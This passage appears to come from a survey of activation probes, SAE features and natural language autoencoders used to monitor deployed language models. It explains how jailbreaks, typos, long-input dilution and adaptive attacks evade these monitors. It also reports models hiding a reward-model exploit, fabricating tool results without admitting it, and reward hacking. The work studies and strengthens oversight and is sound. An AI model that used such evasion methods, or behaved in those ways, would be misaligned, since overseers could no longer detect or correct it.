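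They did this for five deception datasets and, with a different cast of characters, five datasets on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For most combinations of training and test sets, the three-number probes transferred better than ordinary ones. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done badly. Some probes got worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, presumably because they had lost cues that worked only there. Individual gains are uncertain because eight of the ten test sets have 22 to 150 examples, and an AUROC of about 0.7 from 40 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

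The failures that von Klinski and colleagues found came from probes that confused a character's behaviour with the truth of an answer. Persona directions might also make this problem worse, because they represent the sort of character the model is playing. Mahadik and Skapars didn't test the method on true and false answers by the same character, a test that would show whether it has this weakness.

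A simpler option is to collect a few examples of the exact behaviour to be monitored. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with only one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of easily collected negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Adding positive examples written by a language model also helped when it doubled their number, but increasing the number ten or twenty times made results worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. These gains were on text like the training data. On text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised the spam probes' AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced the share of spam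 caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

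## Jailbreak prompts and very long inputs

The Serbian sentences and Java programs in earlier tests were unfamiliar, but nobody picked them because a detector failed on them. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt, by contrast, wants to get past the model's safeguards and will keep whatever works. Typos, very long inputs such as a whole code repository, and many turns of conversation are usually innocent, but someone with bad intentions can also use them.

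Researchers have tested probes directly on jailbreak prompts and very long inputs. There is less evidence about SAE features. Researchers have measured how many features are active and how well classifiers built on them work, but nobody appears to have scored the features' explanations on jailbreak prompts.

### Why an average says little about an attacker

An average miss rate can hide a failure on a rare kind of input, as with the invented file-deletion feature. The average still predicts performance for ordinary users if the test set resembles what they send. But an attacker can choose to send only the kind of prompt that the detector misses most often. If the detector misses every prompt of a kind that makes up 1% of the test set and catches all the rest, its average miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that kind can evade the detector every time.

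Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

### Typos

Even accidental changes to a prompt can weaken a probe more than its AUROC suggests. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In a separate check on three models, a language model judged that the errors left their interpretation of the request unchanged in about 95% of cases.

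A typo changes the activation sharply at the misspelt word, but most of the change is gone ten tokens later. Probes that read the whole message therefore lost at most half a percentage point. When every other word had a typo, a probe that averaged over the message lost 16.8 points, compared with about 4 for probes that can weight some tokens more than others. Appending a short fixed text to the message and reading the activation at the end of that text helped the single-token probe most, cutting its loss from 12 points to 0.6.

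### More active features

Typos also affect SAE features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple, typo-free children's stories. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change the number of tokens. They then put typos into test stories and counted how many different SAE features were active at least once. The number rose steadily with the share of misspelt words and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

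If the number of active features rises by 30%, at least $0.3/1.3$, or 23%, of the features now active were off for the clean version of the same story. The story still means the same thing, so someone reading the explanations of these features would probably see concepts that aren't in it. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but they didn't check the features' explanations, and a feature for misspelt words would correctly activate here.

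Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar increase in features. Its accuracy on a standard exam-style benchmark fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. In Llama, a misspelt word often takes more tokens than the correct one, which may account for part of the increase.

The evidence on jailbreaks is narrower than the abstract of Suresh and colleagues' paper implies. They ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts through Llama and picked the 100 features that correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these were active at the end of a successful jailbreak and 5.3 at the end of an unsuccessful one. Some gap was inevitable because they had picked the features for their correlation with success, though successful jailbreaks also had more active features in total. The researchers did not compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts.

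The features seem connected to the model's behaviour. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its feature values on successful jailbreaks moved towards their averages on unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model did not refuse harmless requests more often.

A monitor could treat an unusually high number of active features as a sign that explanations are less reliable. This wouldn't work with SAEs that activate a fixed number of features per token, such as those of Galichin and colleagues. In these SAEs, each extra feature displaces another, so the same problem would show up as features failing to activate when they should.

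### What probes for malicious prompts learn

Developers often train a probe for malicious prompts on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. Across seven models, probes trained on one harmful dataset caught 0–43% of the harmful prompts in two others. They correctly classified 79–95% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset, so they were mostly treating unfamiliar text as harmless. The paper doesn't report AUROCs for this test, and part of the failure could be a shift in scores that a new threshold would fix.

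To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 74–79% of these harmless rewrites for the AdvBench dataset. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites more freely without changing their meaning, the false alarm rate fell to between 0.2% and 17%. The probes had therefore relied heavily on how harmful prompts in these datasets are phrased. They also responded to individual words, and flagged 40–80% of the safe but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest.

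A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the dataset pairs, so high accuracy there did not require understanding harm. But the models could recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was safe, all three were right at least 96% of the time.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use some of this ability by appending a short instruction to classify the message and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. They trained on a mix of 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. The instruction raised the average AUROC on the omitted datasets by up to 4 points, depending on the model. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no further explanation, helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", except at strict thresholds, where the real names helped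 more.

### SAE features on unseen jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would ignore cues like these, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their probes had to detect harmful intent, whether or not the model complied with the request. The training data included four jailbreaks and two ways of turning a harmful-looking prompt into a harmless task, such as counting its words. The test data came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

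| Probe | Similar prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Clearly worse, even on the training data | Clearly worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The SAEs were first trained on ordinary text, and training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. On the new prompts, a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. These results surprised Smith and colleagues and partly led their team to move away from basic research on SAEs.

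Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* reached the same conclusion with six datasets and four models of up to 70 billion parameters. In every model, SAE features were worse at detecting jailbreaks than a linear probe on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues' result on translated and encoded prompts remains an exception.

The near-perfect linear probe is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results. The difference most likely comes from the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Their harmless tasks also included alarming words, so those words no longer distinguished harmful examples from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues trained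 their probes without these safeguards. The two groups also used different measures, AUROC and accuracy, which may explain part of the gap.

The features were therefore most useful for finding faults in the data, which also improved the linear probe. Two new jailbreaks are a small sample of what attackers might write. Smith and colleagues chose them before testing the probes, and nobody then searched for prompts that the linear probe would miss.

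### Why pooling fails on long inputs

A probe gives every token a score, and something has to combine these into one score for the whole prompt. This step is called pooling. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. The simplest choice is the mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

An attention probe also learns an importance $a_j$ for each token and takes a weighted mean:

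$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_j}}$$

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, introduced a probe that calculates this weighted mean within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}$$

In an invented example, a prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, each with a score of 5 and an importance of 8. All other tokens are harmless and have a score of −0.5 and an importance of 0. The alarm goes off when the pooled score is above 0. The table shows the pooled score as the amount of harmless text grows.

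| Pooling | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| Attention | 4.99 | 4.91 | −0.16 |
| Highest run of ten | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Averaging over tokens no longer flags a harmful prompt once it is longer than 220 tokens. Attention weighting gives each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, so it continues to flag the prompt until the length reaches roughly 600,000 tokens.

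Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, as does Anthropic's use of each feature's highest activation. If one in a million runs of ordinary text crosses the threshold, and we treat the runs as independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens raises an alarm 59% of the time.

Detectors that read text also miss more in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the share of unsafe inputs the models caught fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at 32,000. When repeats of the unsafe passage filled the same length, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text, and the rest from length itself.

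### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers trained mainly on short prompts, with a few longer conversations, and tested on nine kinds of input. The long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

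The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was instructed to judge each prompt. "Ten-token" is the new probe described above, which the team selected for further work.

| Test prompts | Mean | Attention | Ten-token | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
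| Several turns, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On long attacks, the mean and attention probes failed almost completely, as expected from the invented example. The paper says at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but the attention probe here raised none on harmless inputs and missed most of the attacks. The ten-token probe solved most of the problem without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked equally well, with 1.3% of attacks missed and 1.2% of harmless prompts flagged, but it cost 22 times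 as much.

The team also tried MultiMax probes, which add up the highest single-token scores from several sets of weights. One with 20 sets missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Other versions had far fewer false alarms. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar solutions by itself. Its final probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

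Some differences in the table are based on few examples. All but one of the published rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that most of the detectors were tested on 231 prompts. If so, the ten-token probe missed about 7 and Gemini missed about 14. The rates for harmless conversations are consistent with a sample of only 61 conversations.

The new probe did worse on conversations than on long prompts. In conversational attacks, the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns, and every run of ten tokens may look harmless. The training set also had only 41 such conversations.

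### Results under red-teaming

The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring deliberate evasion. The ten-token probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42.5% of adaptive ones, so testing it only on known jailbreaks would have greatly underestimated how many adaptive ones it misses. The attention probe's figures are almost the same, so the better pooling that fixed the problem with long inputs barely helped with adaptive jailbreaks.

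These attacks are only loosely "adaptive". For the final test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once, without feedback from the probe, and another model checked that the response to it was harmful. An earlier method that used feedback was not significantly better. Because the final prompts were not tailored to the probe, the 42.5% is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

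One probe in the study missed only 3.9% of the adaptive attacks, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. No method had both a low miss rate on these attacks and an acceptable number of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. All of their detectors also missed some known jailbreaks.

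### Pairing a probe with a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer adaptive attacks than most of the probes, but running it on every prompt costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two. With a probe score $g$ and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the rule is

$$
\text{decision} =
\begin{cases}
\text{allow} & \text{if } g \le \tau_1 \\
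\text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < g < \tau_2 \\
\text{flag} & \text{if } g \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

The evaluation used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Combining the probe with Gemini, with about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini, gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars overlap. Even at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, the combination did slightly better than Gemini alone.

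This arrangement works if the probe is uncertain about the prompts it would get wrong. An attack that scores below $\tau_1$ never reaches the language model, so an attacker only has to get the probe to give a score that low. Kramár and colleagues measure error over all nine kinds of prompt together, and the improvement they report doesn't show how well the probe and language model would do against someone deliberately trying to lower the score.

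A more recent probe does better on long agent transcripts. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on activations from Reflection AI's model Beam, using more than a million labelled passages, many from automated attacks on agents. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that followed. It updates a running summary at every token instead of pooling at the end. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless transcripts, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model given the text.

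Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Beam. With the probe, the share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Gray Swan had adapted those attacks to Beam without the probe, so a replay can't measure how often attackers would succeed if they also faced the probe and could discard the attempts it caught and build on the rest.

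## Models that describe each activation in free text

An SAE feature usually gets one explanation, which is then used wherever the feature is active. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a new description of every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

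An NLA describes each activation individually, so a tool call gets its own description instead of an explanation written from web text. It also doesn't rely on a fixed list of features, which could be missing a concept. But the model that writes the descriptions learns to do so mostly from ordinary text, so it may describe activations from an agent session less accurately than those from a web page. Several teams have tested NLAs on agent transcripts, often indirectly, but nobody appears to have measured their accuracy separately for source code or for languages other than English.

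### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers insert the activation where one token of the prompt would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's output, training minimises

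$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

This reconstruction error is the first term of the SAE loss, except that a paragraph of English replaces the list of active features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

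Training has two stages:

1. *Warm start.* An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude saw the text but not the activation. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone explained 30–40% of the variance.
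2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbalizer describes new activations, and training favours the descriptions that lead to the best reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions at the same time.

About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, the general text a model is first trained on. The rest came from the later training of earlier Claude models. For the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, half of the second-stage activations came from chats.

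The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

An NLA may work better than an SAE on unfamiliar text because its verbalizer, unlike an SAE, starts with everything the original model has learned, including anything about Python or Serbian.

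### Tool results, evaluations and a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem and told it to run code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis with SAE features supported the finding that the model had relied on its own earlier answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's result.

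Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the team to suspect that the cause was some training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and the team later found such examples.

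The largest test concerned evaluation awareness, meaning a model's suspicion that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, leaving out tool calls. They flagged the transcript if a language model found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. These are some of the results, including figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers:

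| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

The Claude Code figure is the closest thing to a false positive rate for real agent sessions. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA's explanations reflected the topic rather than a suspicion. A "deception" feature has the same ambiguity when a model reads a phishing email. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, close to the figure for the destructive-action test.

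The percentages also depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If mentions were independent, a mention in just 0.6% of descriptions would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned testing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage.

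The differences between groups are more convincing than the percentages. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the NLA's measurements in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measurements or left them unchanged in all eleven cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these experiments show some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment.

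Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared an NLA with an SAE in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had been trained on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. It had then learned to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at the same layer, on generic text that excluded those documents. An AI auditor with the NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

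The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the fictional study, even though the text used to train it as a verbalizer never mentioned the study. This supports the argument that a verbalizer can describe concepts missing from that text, but only if its starting model had already learned them. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs at a later layer described specific habits but not the reward-model idea.

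### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One description of a rhyme about a hungry rabbit quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues had a language model check individual claims in descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA. The text supported 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean royal records, for example, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

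The researchers suggest several checks:

- Compare claims about the text with the text itself.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true.
- Delete a claim and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to settle individual cases.
- Confirm any important conclusion with another method, such as changing the prompt.

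This analysis used only texts that resembled pretraining data, so it gives no error rate for agent sessions. It also covers only claims about the input, and a claim that the model is hiding something can't be compared with the transcript in the same way. Themes are more reliable than specifics, but a person watching an agent often needs the specifics, because "file management" is a correct theme whether the agent is deleting a temporary file or the customer database.

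Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in an NLA for Qwen3-8B by adding a reward for factual accuracy. With the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors by becoming vague and hedged. Applying it only for the last 50 of 550 training steps improved accuracy with little loss of detail.

### Good reconstructions and false descriptions

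*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them. The paper also cites an experiment with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) whose initial training taught it to make implausible claims. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

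To measure what readers can learn from descriptions, Denamganaï took about 95 chatbot conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and several fluent versions with one or two false details. Another model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. If $s$ is its score and $s_0$ is its score when the descriptions are shuffled, the gain is

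$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% for a model that read the conversation itself. Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, depending on the reading method. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details.

The transcript is always the better source for facts about the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal something the transcript can't show, namely whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method improved results on a similar task, and they suspect that activations contain little of this information. Denamganaï's probe result suggests that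 activations do contain it, although the models and tasks were different.

More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, after the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

### Tests on agent transcripts

*Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) reports the most direct test on agent transcripts. Bowkis and Africa gave a monitor transcripts, some of which contained reward hacking, and described its activations at eight evenly spaced positions. The monitor was one of three small or mid-sized open models. A small language model that read these descriptions could barely distinguish hacks from honest work.

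The descriptions mostly covered the format of the text. For one task, a description from a hacking run began "Code documentation format with CLI tool descriptions", and one from an honest run began "Technical CLI output format with numbered tests". Both may well be accurate, but neither helps to detect the hack.

Descriptions were more useful after the researchers asked the monitor whether the agent had hacked its reward. A word-counting classifier trained on descriptions of the activation at the monitor's answer did better than the monitor's yes-or-no answer on two of the three datasets. A probe on the same activation did best overall, and the monitor's written reasoning was also usually more informative than the descriptions. As in the Diplomacy study, these results concern the model that read the transcript, not the agent.

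Bazzani and Mossing read an agent's activations with an NLA trained entirely on web text. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts looked like this. This is encouraging evidence of transfer from web text to agents, but the researchers knew where the invented text was. Someone who didn't know would have to check many positions, and checking 20 per session would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of honest sessions, if the errors were independent. Results also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLAs.

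Checking every position is rarely practical. An Anthropic NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to check fewer positions, using 4.7 million descriptions from four open models. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, was almost as likely to turn up a relevant description as reading all of them. The typical transcript was under 300 tokens long, and the researchers haven't tested longer agent transcripts.

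One of Torrielli and colleagues' datasets contains prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input and meant to replace the user's task. Descriptions mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times more often inside the injected text than outside it. In another dataset, the model had instructions to protect an access code, and most descriptions seemed relevant to an attack even when there was none. The researchers measured only whether a description was on topic, so these results don't show how many were correct.

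### Reuse on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model may degrade an NLA less than it degrades feature explanations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned copies of four models. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B.

Torrielli and colleagues provide better evidence that the descriptions remain informative. They used copies of a model that were each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. On prompts that didn't contain the word, the NLA's descriptions included the right word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The copies had read identical text, so the difference must have come from their activations. Neither study tested a fine-tuned model on long agent transcripts, where both the model and the text would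 be unfamiliar to the NLA.

### Oracles and SAEVerbalizer

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on tasks with known answers, including classifying text, predicting nearby tokens and answering questions about a system prompt. The question makes an oracle easier to direct than an NLA, but it can also suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewording of the question shifted oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Denamganaï found that an oracle's answer to a general question was little better than an NLA's description for telling true accounts from false ones, with a gain of 19%.

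An oracle can also seem to read a model's thoughts when it has only recovered the input text from the activation and drawn its own conclusions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, identify this as a major obstacle to testing oracles. They improved the training data and gave the oracle more layers to read, but its abilities increased only slightly. In another test, reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle predicted whether a model was about to answer A or B with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance.

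*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the SAE but changes how each feature is explained. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model to explain the feature. The trained model can then explain a new feature without example text. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's was "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active.

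SAEVerbalizer depends on a corpus indirectly, because its training examples were Neuronpedia explanations written from top-activating text. Meng and colleagues filtered out the poor ones, but warn that SAEVerbalizer may inherit errors from the rest. In its best configuration, for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52–81% of features, depending on the test set. With equal amounts of training data, agreement at layer 53, where Karne's miss rates for Serbian were highest, was about half that at layer 16. Even when the two explanations agree, both can be wrong about Serbian or code.

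## Using explanations and probes to monitor deployed agents

A monitor has to turn thousands of activation scores into one decision, such as whether to stop a session. It usually scores each token, pools the scores across the session and compares the result with a threshold. Flagged sessions then go to a second check, and any still flagged go to human reviewers. A wrong explanation or a misleading probe name causes different problems at each stage.

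Suppose a company monitors its coding agent with a feature whose explanation, "stealing credentials", was written from news stories about hacking. The agent prints a file of access keys, but the feature stays off because the command looks nothing like a news story. No later stage of monitoring will catch this unless something else in the session raises an alarm. The agent then reads a tutorial on protecting passwords, and the feature is strongly on at one token. If the monitor keeps only the highest score, that token sets the session's score. The company chose a threshold that 1% of chatbot conversations would cross, but coding sessions are longer and mention passwords more often, so a much larger share of harmless sessions will cross it.

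A language model then reads the flagged sessions and drops those in which the agent was only reading. This removes many false alarms, but if the model's prompt includes the explanation, it may mistake an ordinary login for theft. Finally, a reviewer gets an alert headed "stealing credentials". If the feature also represents disapproval of theft, as Anthropic's steering experiments suggest for its unsafe-code feature, the agent may have been about to refuse, and the reviewer will misread the alert. Vague explanations can cause the opposite error, because a reviewer who learns only that "numerical values" triggered a warning may well dismiss a real case.

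### False alarms in a million sessions

Take an invented service with a million agent sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 60% of the harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 60 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only one alert in 168 is correct. If a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alerts that are correct is

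$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harm is this rare, the ratio of correct to false alerts is roughly $\pi d / f$. A distribution shift that halves detection and doubles false alarms therefore makes the ratio four times worse:

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 60 | 9,999 | 0.60% |
| After the shift | 30 | 19,998 | 0.15% |
| After resetting the threshold to a 1% false positive rate | 21 | 9,999 | 0.21% |

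The last row assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow normal distributions with equal spread. Resetting the threshold halves the number of false alerts, but detection drops further because the shift has moved the two groups' scores closer together. Under the same assumption, AUROC falls only from 0.97 to 0.86, which would still look good in a paper. A new threshold helps much more when all the scores have moved by a similar amount, as seems to have happened with the harmfulness direction in low-resource languages.

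At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 840 hours before the shift and 1,670 after it. A second check that keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave them with 54 correct and 100 false alerts before the shift, and 27 correct and 200 false ones after it. This keeps the workload manageable, but the second check does not catch the harmful sessions that the monitor misses, which rise from 40 to 70.

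### A probe backed by a text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations throughout every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. When the system ran in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

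The probe has to judge text as it appears, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful halfway through, ordinary training would teach the probe to find the harmless first half suspicious. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the training error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

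A position with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless first half therefore has almost no influence, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange greatly increases the loss.

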